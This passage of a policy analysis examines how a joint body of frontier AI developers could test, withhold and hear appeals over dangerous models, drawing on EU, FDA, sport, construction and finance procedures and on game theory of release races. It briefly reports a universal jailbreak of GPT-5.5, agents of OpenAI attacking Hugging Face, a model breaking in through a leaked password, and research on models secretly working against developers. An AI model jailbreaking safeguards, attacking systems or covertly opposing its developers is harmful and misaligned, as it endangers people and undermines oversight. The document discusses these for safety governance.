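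The White House accord might ease the problem, because its signatories promised to meet regularly and establish safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggested that this clause could be the accord's most important part if it works as the waiver Amodei wanted. Whether it does is uncertain. A president's approval may discourage federal agencies from suing, but it probably doesn't stop private plaintiffs, and other countries have their own competition laws. Amodei asked for permission to hold conversations, but a body that could stop a product would probably need protection from Congress.

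In the meantime, the body can reduce the legal risk by publishing its criteria, admitting any developer that meets them, and basing each decision on evidence about a single model. An independent auditor could keep developers from seeing each other's prices, launch dates and product plans. A coordinated slowdown among frontier developers, which Hassabis suggested the body might organize, would be much harder to defend in court because it would restrict models that nobody had found dangerous.

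### Developers that never join

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination, and 李 reported that Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside SAFA's first round. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but disagreed about who should write them. Gomez might join a body that gave smaller developers a real share of its votes, but Zuckerberg objects to collective control itself.

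A joint body would have even less power over Chinese developers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* pointed out that Hassabis had not explained how an American body would compel companies such as DeepSeek to submit their models. Hassabis hoped the label "frontier" would carry prestige, but a developer can get plenty of prestige by publishing a powerful model for anyone to download.

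Access to the American market is a stronger incentive. If Congress made the tests compulsory for models sold in the United States, foreign developers that wanted American customers would have to pass them. Kahn compares this to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions many other countries' regulators rely on. The requirement would still not cover a model built only for a foreign military, and it would do little about weights published abroad.

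Without such a law, the body could test a non-member's model once it was public and warn people about what it found. It could also certify its members' models, so that cautious customers and insurers could ask for the certificate. Members could also refuse cloud services to a developer that didn't join, which might work because Google is one of the largest providers. But a joint refusal to deal with a competitor would greatly increase their antitrust risk and strengthen Gomez's accusation.

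Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued that international standards bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force succeeded because non-compliance carried real penalties, according to TechCentral. With voluntary compliance, he said, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". The task force, which fights money laundering, has no direct power over banks. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier. An AI body could similarly list frontier models that had failed its tests or never taken them, and leave each cloud provider, insurer and large customer to decide whether to deal with the developers. Listing could put real pressure on a company that sells a hosted model, but it would have little effect on anyone running downloaded weights.

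## How could a decision be appealed?

A joint body might vote two to one to withhold a model when the developer is convinced that the majority misread the threshold and tested the wrong version. Without an appeal procedure, the developer can only obey or leave the agreement. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic had to negotiate its return to the market.

Whoever drafts an appeal procedure has to decide who may appeal, on what grounds and to whom. They also have to decide whether to rerun the tests or only review the reasoning, how the parties can argue about secret evidence, and whether the model stays withheld during the appeal. Signatories could borrow from working procedures in sport, construction, commercial arbitration, finance and medicine, though none fits AI exactly.

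### Who may bring a challenge, and on what grounds?

A developer whose model is withheld has an obvious claim to an appeal, since it loses sales. But if only developers can appeal, appeals will correct decisions to withhold safe models and not decisions to release dangerous ones, because developers won't contest a release.

Suppose 100 models reach the panel, as in the earlier voting example, with 20 of them over the threshold and two of three votes needed for a hold. The panel correctly holds about 18 of the 20 and wrongly holds about two of the 80 safe models. The developer of every held model then appeals to a second panel, which decides from scratch and gets one case in ten wrong. The second panel releases nearly all the safe models it reviews, but also about 1.8 dangerous ones, which raises the total number of dangerous models released from 2.1 to 3.9. Even for hosted models, where a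 wrongful release does five times as much harm as a wrongful hold, the appeals do over four times as much harm as good.

Nearly nine in ten holds in this example are correct, so to break even on hosted models, the second panel could release no more than about 2% of the dangerous ones. The reviewers should therefore overturn a hold only if they find a specific error, rather than voting again on the same evidence. Such errors include a misread threshold, a faulty test, the wrong model version, an evaluator with a conflict of interest, and failure to give the developer a chance to respond.

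Someone also needs to be able to contest a clearance, and a government institute is the natural candidate. According to *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally refuses appeals from anyone but the company that applied, because outsiders are unlikely to have the necessary information. That reason is weaker for AI, since an institute that has tested a model may know more about a dangerous capability than the developer does. A joint body may also depend on developers for its money, whereas the FDA's reviewers don't sell the drugs they review.

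Employees and rivals are harder cases. An employee may know that the company gave evaluators a weakened model, but formally challenging the decision would expose her to retaliation. The AI Evaluator Forum asked that embedded evaluators be protected from retaliation, and employees would need at least as much protection. A rival may have found a real jailbreak, but it also benefits from delaying the model's release.

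Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that may present systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to act on it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* sets out. Employees and rivals could similarly give their evidence to the joint body's staff, who would open a challenge in the body's name if the evidence held up.

### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

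The closest thing to an appeal in AI law is Article 52 of the AI Act, which lets a developer, or "provider", dispute whether its model presents systemic risk. Article 51, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, sets the test. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. It also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

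The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, because the model counts as presenting systemic risk if those arguments don't convince the Commission.

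The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answers.

In both cases the provider is arguing before the institution that makes the decision. For outside review, it can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months of being notified. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, and a further appeal to the Court of Justice can raise only points of law. EU judges also tend to give the Commission some latitude on complex technical assessments. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls systemic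 risk a "flexible yet uncertain legal category", so that latitude could be wide here.

Article 52 covers how a model is legally classified, not whether it can be released. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). A provider that argues unsuccessfully against this classification has more duties but can still sell the model.

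A release agreement could adopt the requirement for new reasons, which stops a developer from repeating a failed argument. The six-month wait would be too long, though. Anthropic was already assessing Mythos 5.1 about three months after it released Mythos 5, so a developer might have replaced the disputed model before it could ask for the decision to be reconsidered.

### Which disputes need an expert, and which need an arbitrator?

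In expert determination, the parties ask a specialist to settle a technical question, such as how much oil a field holds, and agree beforehand to accept the answer. The specialist can investigate independently. Courts usually interfere only if the specialist answered the wrong question or acted dishonestly.

In arbitration, the parties ask private judges to hear both sides and decide what their contract entitles them to. Courts in most countries will enforce the result under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty.

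Disputes over AI models usually involve both kinds of question, and the signatories can separate them.

| Disagreement | Who should settle it |
|---|---|
| An attack worked 3 times in 10 for one evaluator and 6 times in 10 for another | An expert, by running it more often |
| Whether the evaluators tested the version due for release | An expert, by comparing the files |
| How much a better harness raises the score | An expert, by running the model in both |
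| Which harness the threshold refers to | Arbitrators |
| Whether a break-in by an unintended route counts as a success | Arbitrators, after which an expert recounts the runs |
| Whether a condition in one column of a policy also limits the next, as in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute | Arbitrators |
| Whether a model can "substitute" for scarce expertise | Arbitrators decide how much expertise the word covers, and experts decide whether the model has it |
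| Whether a weapon design would work | Neither, if finding out means building it, so the burden of proof decides |

Arbitrators should decide what "substitute" means, because an expert who did so would be rewriting the agreement. An expert should decide whether 60 successes in 100 runs proves a rate above 50%, since arbitrators would be guessing at the statistics. If each group had to wait for the other, the appeal could take weeks. It would be quicker for the expert to report the result under every plausible reading of the threshold, so that the arbitrators have to choose a reading only if the choice changes the outcome.

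### Testing the same model again

In sport, anti-doping officials divide an athlete's sample between two sealed bottles, A and B, so that it can be retested. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in A, the athlete can have the same laboratory test B. If B doesn't confirm the result, the case is normally dropped.

A developer could preserve the exact model that evaluators tested. It can keep the parameters on its own servers if it gives the joint body a cryptographic hash, which is a short string calculated from the parameter file. Any change to the file would change the hash. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that the system in use, including its configuration, matches the one they evaluated, so the preserved copy should include the safeguards and settings.

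The comparison with sport fails because a negative second test is weaker evidence about an AI model. A laboratory looks for a known substance with an established method, but an AI evaluator can miss a capability by not trying hard enough. The evaluators in the voting example each detect 80% of crossings and wrongly flag 10% of safe models. After one of them flags a model, it has a 67% chance of being over the threshold. If a second evaluator then finds nothing, the chance falls only to 31%. Sport's rule would release the model at that point, although under the earlier figures even a hosted model should be withheld if the chance is above 17%. Two negative retests would lower the chance to 9%, which is low enough for a hosted model, but an open-weight release, with its 2% limit, would need four.

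A retest should start by reviewing the runs in which the first evaluator saw the model succeed, because finding out why it succeeded is usually quicker than repeating the evaluation. If a recording shows that the model broke in because someone had left the password in the test files, the finding should be discarded. If it shows a real attack, the second evaluator's failure to repeat it matters much less.

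Once the retest is over, the signatories need a cutoff for new evidence. Under the FDA's procedure, a company that disagrees with a scientific decision first asks the original reviewers to reconsider, then appeals to an official at the next level of management, who considers only the information behind the original decision. Even a new analysis of old data has to go back to the original reviewers, because it might have changed their decision. The official can consult an advisory committee but doesn't have to follow its advice.

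The FDA aims to respond within 30 days, but it may respond by requesting a meeting or more information, which starts another 30 days. It reissued the guidance in 2019.

For AI, this rule would stop a developer from turning an appeal into a series of new experiments. A developer that trains a better classifier during its appeal has changed the system, so it should submit the new version to the original panel. But evidence about AI models changes faster than evidence about drugs, so new evidence of danger, such as a universal jailbreak, should open a new case at once, even if it emerges during an appeal. The FDA's appeals also stay within the agency, which is a poor model for a joint body whose independence is in doubt.

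### Does the model stay on hold?

Arbitrators can decide disputes quickly. At each Olympic Games, the Court of Arbitration for Sport sets up a temporary division, where a panel normally has to decide within 24 hours of an application. The panel can establish the facts itself, appoint an expert, or decide the urgent part of a dispute and send the rest to the court's ordinary procedure. Hall & Wilcox's *Milano Cortina 2026 Winter Olympics* describes this process at the 2026 Winter Games, where a separate division handled doping cases.

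A 24-hour panel could decide what a threshold means, or whether the developer had a fair hearing. It could not test a model properly in that time, and CAS arbitrators all have legal training, so they would depend on someone else's tests. A fast ruling also matters less here than in sport, because a developer that wins a few weeks later can still release its model, while an athlete kept out of a final has missed it.

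A developer may ask to suspend a hold while its appeal is heard. The Court of Arbitration for Sport decides similar requests by considering whether the applicant faces irreparable harm, how likely it is to win, and whether its interests outweigh everyone else's. Delayed sales rarely cause irreparable harm, but an open-weight release can't be undone, so a panel should almost never lift a hold on open weights during an appeal. For a hosted model, it could allow access to a limited group of vetted users, as the US government did with Mythos 5.

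Construction contracts deal with the same problem by requiring the parties to comply with a decision while they contest it. Under the 2017 Red Book, a standard contract from the engineers' federation FIDIC, the parties appoint a dispute board at the start of the project that visits the site regularly. Pinsent Masons' *How the FIDIC Red Book handles enforcing dispute adjudication board decisions* explains that the board has 84 days to decide a dispute. Both sides must comply promptly, even if one gives notice within 28 days that it rejects the decision. Either side can generally start arbitration 28 days after that notice, which could be as late as day 140.

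The duty to comply has little effect unless someone enforces it. Without enforcement, a party could "wantonly disregard" the board, according to Construction Arbitration and Alternative Dispute Resolution's *Enforcement of DAB decisions under the FIDIC forms of contract*. The 2017 FIDIC contract therefore lets the other side take a failure to comply straight to arbitration. A release agreement could enforce the duty by making a developer forfeit its deposit if it breaks a hold.

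A standing panel that already knows the signatories' models would save weeks, but 84 days is too long for a commercial release. The bigger difference from construction is that most construction disputes are about money, which the winner can recover later. "Comply first" works when the decision is to hold a model, because the panel can lift the hold. It is dangerous when the decision clears an open-weight model, because complying means publishing the weights before anyone hears the challenge. The developer of an open-weight model should have to wait to release it until the time for challenges has passed. A hosted release could go ahead, since the developer can withdraw it.

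An emergency arbitrator can act before the full tribunal meets. Under its *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) normally appoints one within two days of an application. The arbitrator then has 15 days from receiving the file to issue an order, unless the president of the ICC's court extends the limit. If that is too slow, the arbitrator can issue a preliminary order without telling the other side, but must then hear the other side immediately. The full tribunal can cancel the order and isn't bound by the arbitrator's findings.

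Emergency arbitration is well tested: the ICC (2026) had handled 287 emergency applications between 2012 and May. A joint body could use it to stop a release planned for the next morning without prejudging the case. However, it works only against a company that has, or may have, agreed to arbitrate, so it couldn't stop a developer outside the agreement. Emergency arbitrators usually protect property or evidence for a later hearing, and few could judge whether a recording of an attack shows real skill.

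### Review from outside the body

A panel chosen by the joint body may hesitate to overrule that body. FINRA combines internal and external review. A three-member panel hears a disciplinary case, and the broker can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. According to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*, the council checks whether the findings were legally correct and factually supported, and the sanction is on hold during this appeal. The broker can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal court of appeals. The sanction applies during the SEC appeal unless the SEC suspends it.

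*Frank Black v. SEC* (US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, 2026) describes an appeal that took more than four and a half years. FINRA barred Frank Black, the owner of a brokerage, for life. He appealed to the SEC in May 2019 and remained barred until the SEC lifted the bar in December 2023. Other parts of the case, which began in 2015, were still before a federal appeals court in March 2026. Outside review caught a problem that FINRA's own council had missed, but if an AI developer had to wait that long, its model would be obsolete by the time it regained the right to sell it.

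The law may also require outside review if the body's decisions carry the force of law. When FINRA tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court blocked the expulsion until the SEC could review it. The court thought that expulsion without this review probably broke constitutional limits on giving government power to private bodies, according to WSHB's *Challenging FINRA's Authority*. InvestmentNews' *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities* (2025) reported that FINRA upheld the expulsion in March 2025 but suspended it pending SEC review.

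A voluntary body that relied on contracts would probably avoid this constitutional problem, but it would also lack an overseer like the SEC. If Congress required developers to pass the tests before selling models, as Hassabis envisages for a later stage, a government agency would probably need to review the body's refusals quickly.

One reason the SEC sent part of Black's case back was that FINRA had handed over notes and a memorandum too late. Evaluators in an AI dispute will have stronger reasons to withhold material, which may include classified knowledge about weapons or another developer's trade secrets, but a developer can't identify a faulty test without knowing what the testers did.

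The developer should at least get the prompts, settings and recordings from its own model, since it already has the model that produced the answers. An institute could show its explanation of why an answer would help build a weapon only to reviewers with security clearance. British and Canadian courts sometimes appoint special advocates, cleared lawyers who argue for someone who isn't allowed to see the evidence. A special advocate could do this for a developer, but couldn't ask the company's scientists about the withheld explanation, even though they might be best able to refute it.

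### A sample appeal

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to offer a hosted model, and the agreement requires a hold if the model succeeds in at least half its attempts at a simulated network attack. The developer saw 3 successes in 10 attempts, but a government institute saw 6.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The institute files its finding with recordings and settings. A short hold begins, and the developer preserves the model and files its hash. |
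| 1–2 | The joint body's staff check the recordings and repeat some of the successful runs. They choose a second evaluator at random from a standing list. |
| 3–11 | The second evaluator runs the attack 200 times in the institute's harness and 200 times in the developer's. |
| 12–13 | The developer and the institute read the draft results and correct factual errors. Their remaining objections go on the record. |
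| 15 | The panel decides and gives its reasons. |
| 17 | The time for an appeal ends. |
| 20 | Three arbitrators who took no part in the decision, helped by a technical adviser, rule on the existing record. |

The chance to correct errors and record objections follows a recommendation from Brundage and colleagues. They also want unresolved disputes to go to a process such as arbitration, without significantly delaying the audit.

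Suppose the attack works 120 times in the institute's harness and 70 times in the developer's. The 95% confidence intervals are about 53% to 67% and about 28% to 42%, so the model is over the threshold in the institute's harness and under it in the developer's. The retest has settled the technical dispute but leaves open which harness the agreement requires. If the agreement refers to the best harness available to a well-equipped attacker, the panel extends the hold.

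The developer appeals, claiming that the threshold should refer to the harness its customers will use and that the second evaluator tested an outdated version. The hash disproves the second claim in minutes. The arbitrators read the agreement, reject the first claim and leave the hold in place without rerunning a test. If the developer later adds safeguards that it thinks are sufficient, it submits the new system to the panel as a new case.

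In the earlier example, a two-week hold did a twentieth as much harm as wrongly withholding the model altogether. At that rate, a 20-day hold would do about a fourteenth as much. If the retest has an even chance of revealing a crossing if there is one, the delay is worthwhile for a hosted model with more than about a 3% chance of being over the threshold. Six successes in ten attempts should put the chance well above 3%.

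The timetable suits a dispute about one automated attack. Full independent evaluations often take longer, and a biology dispute might require new trials with human volunteers. In those cases, the panel could extend the hold once, for a stated period. The panel also needs a rule for what happens if it misses its deadline. Letting the developer release the model by default, as the American AI Security Act would, is reasonable for a hosted model but too risky for open weights.

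#### A developer that appeals to buy time

A developer whose model is on hold before launch gains little by prolonging an appeal, because every extra day costs it sales. But if the model is already on the market when the institute reports its finding, the developer can gain from delay. A model that earns $10 million a day would earn $200 million during a 20-day procedure if sales continued throughout. The staff should therefore be able to order temporary restrictions as soon as they have repeated the attack, and the panel's decision should take effect on day 15 even if the developer appeals.

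The developer might also delay access in the hope that the evaluator runs out of time. The signatories can extend the hold by one day for each day of delay the developer causes. Panels of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) can proceed if a party fails to appear, and the joint body could likewise rule using only the institute's evidence if the developer refuses to cooperate.

A developer might also stall in the hope that a rival releases a similar model, which would let it argue that its own model adds little marginal risk. Comparing the model only with those available on day 0, throughout the appeal, would remove that advantage, although the developer could still raise a rival's release in a new case.

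FINRA's council can increase a sanction as well as reduce it, according to FINRA's *National Adjudicatory Council*, and that risk should discourage some weak appeals. Reviewers can't make a finding that a model is over the threshold any harsher, but they could make a developer pay the costs of a hopeless appeal.

#### A rival that challenges to cause delay

Suppose a rival earns an extra $5 million for each day that the developer can't launch. If any complaint automatically started a 20-day hold, the rival could earn an extra $100 million by filing a baseless one. A deposit large enough to deter such complaints would also stop small companies with real evidence from filing.

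In the sample procedure, a rival's complaint would not start a hold until the joint body's staff had repeated the result. If one baseless complaint in twenty still led to a hold, each would be worth $5 million to the rival on average. Requiring a deposit slightly above that, which the rival would lose if the complaint failed, would make baseless complaints unprofitable. The ICC's emergency arbitrators can already make an order conditional on security. Institutes and employees shouldn't have to pay a deposit, since they don't gain sales from a delay.

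The harder case is a rival that finds a real jailbreak in a preview version but waits until the night before launch to report it. The staff could reproduce it, and the danger would be real, so they would have to order the hold. The signatories could require members to report such findings within a few days, but proving when a rival first knew would be difficult.

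## What happens to a disputed decision when a rival is about to release?

A developer can win its appeal after twenty days and still lose customers to a rival that released a comparable model in the meantime. The rival's release also lets the developer argue that releasing its own model would add little risk, so whoever asked for the hold has to explain what harm it would still prevent.

### How long a lead lasts

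Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how long each model stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, including Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

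These figures somewhat overstate the commercial pressure. Epoch counts any increase, however small, as a change at the top, and includes cases where a developer overtook itself, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score, and few customers would have chosen between the models because of it.

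Even so, a 30-day review would take up about 60% of a typical seven-week lead. The US government's voluntary early access lasts up to 30 days, down from 90, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). If such reviews began at random times, a new model would take the lead during roughly half of them. Only two of the 17 leads lasted longer than the 84 days that a FIDIC dispute board has to decide, and none came close to the six-month wait in Article 52 of the EU's AI Act.

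Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or six months on a stricter test of catching up. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their best models. For cyberattack capabilities, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. An October estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months.

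This lag limits what a long hold can achieve. Withholding a hacking model for three weeks gives defenders three more weeks to prepare, but if signatories withhold it for a year, another developer may well publish the weights of an equally capable model after about six months. That could take longer if nobody outside can use the withheld model, because developers can train on a rival model's answers only once it is released.

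### What has happened to testing time

Competition appears to have shortened safety tests well before 2026. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week that spring to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers had days to test OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

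OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. That is plausible for tests that a computer can run and mark, but automation helps less with a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

Outside testers have had widely varying amounts of time with 2026 models. SecureBio had four days with Astra, as described earlier. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. UK AISI was unable to test that version properly, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the changes worked. A few more days might have been enough for UK AISI to check.

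Rivalry between governments, and not only commercial pressure, can evidently shorten evaluators' access to a model, even when the companies are willing to give them more time. UK AISI's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed a report that the White House had also asked both companies not to share their late-September models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. UK AISI did test Astra before release.

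### Promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

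The clause applies the marginal-risk argument to safeguards. But "more protective than the rival's" is a weak minimum when the rival has almost no safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released a comparable model with safeguards rated 2, OpenAI could reduce its own to 3 and still meet that condition. The only remaining limit would be OpenAI's own judgment of overall risk. If other developers adopted the same clause, each reduction could help justify the next.

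The clause also depends on a threshold decision about another developer's model. OpenAI would have to decide that the rival's system had High capability and weaker safeguards, and OpenAI would benefit from both findings. In a release agreement, a joint body could make those findings instead.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

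Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he valued the new policy's emphasis on transparency, but worried that without fixed triggers, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. If leads usually last about seven weeks, a company will seldom have a significant one, so a promise to pause only when it has a significant lead will seldom apply. Anthropic's argument is strongest against pausing alone, and it is also a good argument for a release agreement under which rivals would stop too.

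Nine months later, on 30 November, Anthropic nonetheless announced that it had moved pretraining, the first stage of training, for its latest model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. In an essay, Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

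Anthropic accepted a six-week delay, which is most of a median lead, without any guarantee that rivals would do the same. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests investors did not mind, although The Business Times noted that the shares had fallen the week before. But delaying a model that doesn't exist yet is easier than withholding a finished one that customers are waiting for. Anthropic also chose the length of its own delay, and no outsider had ruled against the company.

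One outsider, Ajeya Cotra of METR, concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She based her conclusion on Anthropic's policy and a METR report. After a review with access to internal data and staff, METR had estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Cotra's conclusion was her own reading of her colleagues' work, and the published report left out some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. If METR is right about the speed, a developer that delays for a fixed time now forgoes about twice as much progress as before.

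### The waiting game

Game theory can show why two developers might both release even though both would prefer to wait. Suppose each has a model under dispute and must choose without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative numbers in each cell below show how good that outcome is for developer A, then for developer B.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
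| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. B faces the same payoffs, so each does better by releasing whatever the other does. Both release and get 2, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. In the formal models of races between AI companies that Bova and colleagues review, companies typically compete by sacrificing safety, under a wide range of assumptions.

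But developers meet again with every new model. Suppose each waits as long as the other has always waited, and releases in every later round if the other ever breaks the pattern. Let $\delta$ be the value a developer places on the next round compared with this one. If both keep waiting, A gets 3 in every round. If A releases now, it gets 4 once and 2 in every round after that. Waiting is at least as good if

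$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta \ge 1/2$. So waiting can last if each developer values the next round at least half as much as the present one. It isn't guaranteed, because if each expects the other to release every time, releasing is still the best response.

With rounds about seven weeks apart, ordinary impatience hardly matters. Even a company that discounts the future by 10% a year has a $\delta$ of about 0.99. The danger comes from a developer that thinks this round may be the last that counts, perhaps because its new model could speed up its research so much that nobody would catch up. Such a developer would also value releasing alone more highly. If releasing alone were worth 12 instead of 4, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.9.

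Zuckerberg disputes the payoffs. According to Fladgate, he argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. If releasing an unsafe model alone were worth less than 3, two developers that trusted each other could wait without any agreement. OpenAI gave his argument some support when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only six days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. However, OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and had just introduced two other models, so it could give up the update without losing its place in the market.

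Disputed determinations make waiting harder to sustain. A developer may release a model because it sincerely believes that the tests put it below the threshold, while its rival sees a broken promise. Suppose there is a chance $e$ in each round that such a misunderstanding ends cooperation for good. The condition becomes

$$\delta(1-e) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the misunderstanding rate $e$ is 20%, $\delta$ must be at least 0.625. If $e$ is above 50%, no amount of patience is enough. A joint body that published its rulings would help even if it couldn't punish anyone, because each developer could check whether the other had permission to release.

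Developers could also agree to milder retaliation, so that one mistake doesn't end the arrangement. If a breach leads to two rounds of releasing followed by a return to waiting, cooperation can hold when $\delta$ is at least about 0.62. A deposit works even in a single round. If a developer forfeits slightly more than one unit for releasing during a hold, it does better by waiting, whatever the other developer does.

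### A developer that never waits

A third developer that has not signed the agreement and always releases would probably take more customers from signatories that withhold, because they have nothing new to sell. This could change the signatories' choice. A loss that was the same whatever they did would not, since the condition depends only on the differences between payoffs.

If it takes half a unit from each signatory when both wait and nothing otherwise, waiting together is worth 2.5 instead of 3, and $\delta$ must be at least 0.75 to sustain the hold. If it takes a full unit, waiting together is worth 2, the same as when everyone releases. Each signatory still has a reason to release alone, so no $\delta$ below one can sustain the hold.

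How much an outsider gains from a hold depends on how far behind it is. Meta, which will probably stay outside SAFA's first round, released Muse Spark in April 2026 with an index score close to GPT-5.2 Pro's from four months earlier. A company about four months behind would have little chance to catch up during a three-week hold, but it might take the lead during a six-month one. Signatories can therefore tolerate short holds even if Meta doesn't join, but they would find long ones much harder.

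A developer outside the agreement that publishes its weights also weakens the safety argument for withholding a model. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it reported no safety tests before the release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said the model was probably not dangerous, but warned that such releases strengthen the argument for American companies to cut corners too, since dangerous models would exist anyway. That argument would be stronger once an open-weight model matched the one on hold. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. GLM-5.2 would therefore have been a poor reason to lift a hold on one of those closed models.

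An open-weight model can do harm even if it is behind the frontier. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack. Such models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

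### What would make a hold easier to bear?

Evaluators can save the most time by starting before the model is finished. Those embedded at OpenAI can use checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months, which is longer than any model's lead over its rivals since GPT-4. The team will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, not whether they cross a threshold for hacking or biology, and Mowshowitz argues that its access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. But threshold tests could also start on checkpoints. If evaluators did 20 days of a 30-day review that way, the finished model would wait only 10 days.

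Evaluators who test early would still have to repeat the most important tests on the final version, as UK AISI's experience with GPT-5.5 illustrates. Early testing is useful for hosted models and even more useful for open-weight ones, because evaluators need extra time to retrain the model as an attacker would, and they can develop their methods on a checkpoint.

A fixed deadline lets a developer plan its launch and stops an institute from delaying a model indefinitely. The clock should start when evaluators receive the access they need, or a developer could use up the time by providing access late. Institutes should also test at the same time. If American authorities took 30 days and UK AISI then took another 30, the 60 days would exceed all but four of the 17 leads. According to The Next Web, the American voluntary review doesn't cover open-weight models, so those models have no deadline.

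If the panel hasn't decided by its deadline, someone may gain by stalling whether the default is to release the model or to withhold it. The developer can answer questions slowly if the default is release, and a rival can keep making new allegations if it is not. For a hosted model, the agreement could give vetted users access at the deadline and require the panel to give reasons for excluding everyone else. Open weights should stay private until the panel decides, because releasing them by default is too risky, but the panel should get only one extension so that the delay doesn't become a permanent ban.

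#### Holding every comparable model

If a hold binds every signatory with a comparable model, the developer that loses the determination doesn't also lose ground to its rivals. In the game, its payoff is 3 instead of 1. Something similar happened from 26 to 30 June 2026, when Fable 5 was offline and OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so neither company could sell its newest model to the general public. The government had not planned a joint hold, and the overlap was too short to show how rivals would behave under one.

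The signatories would have to agree on what "comparable" means. One possible measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

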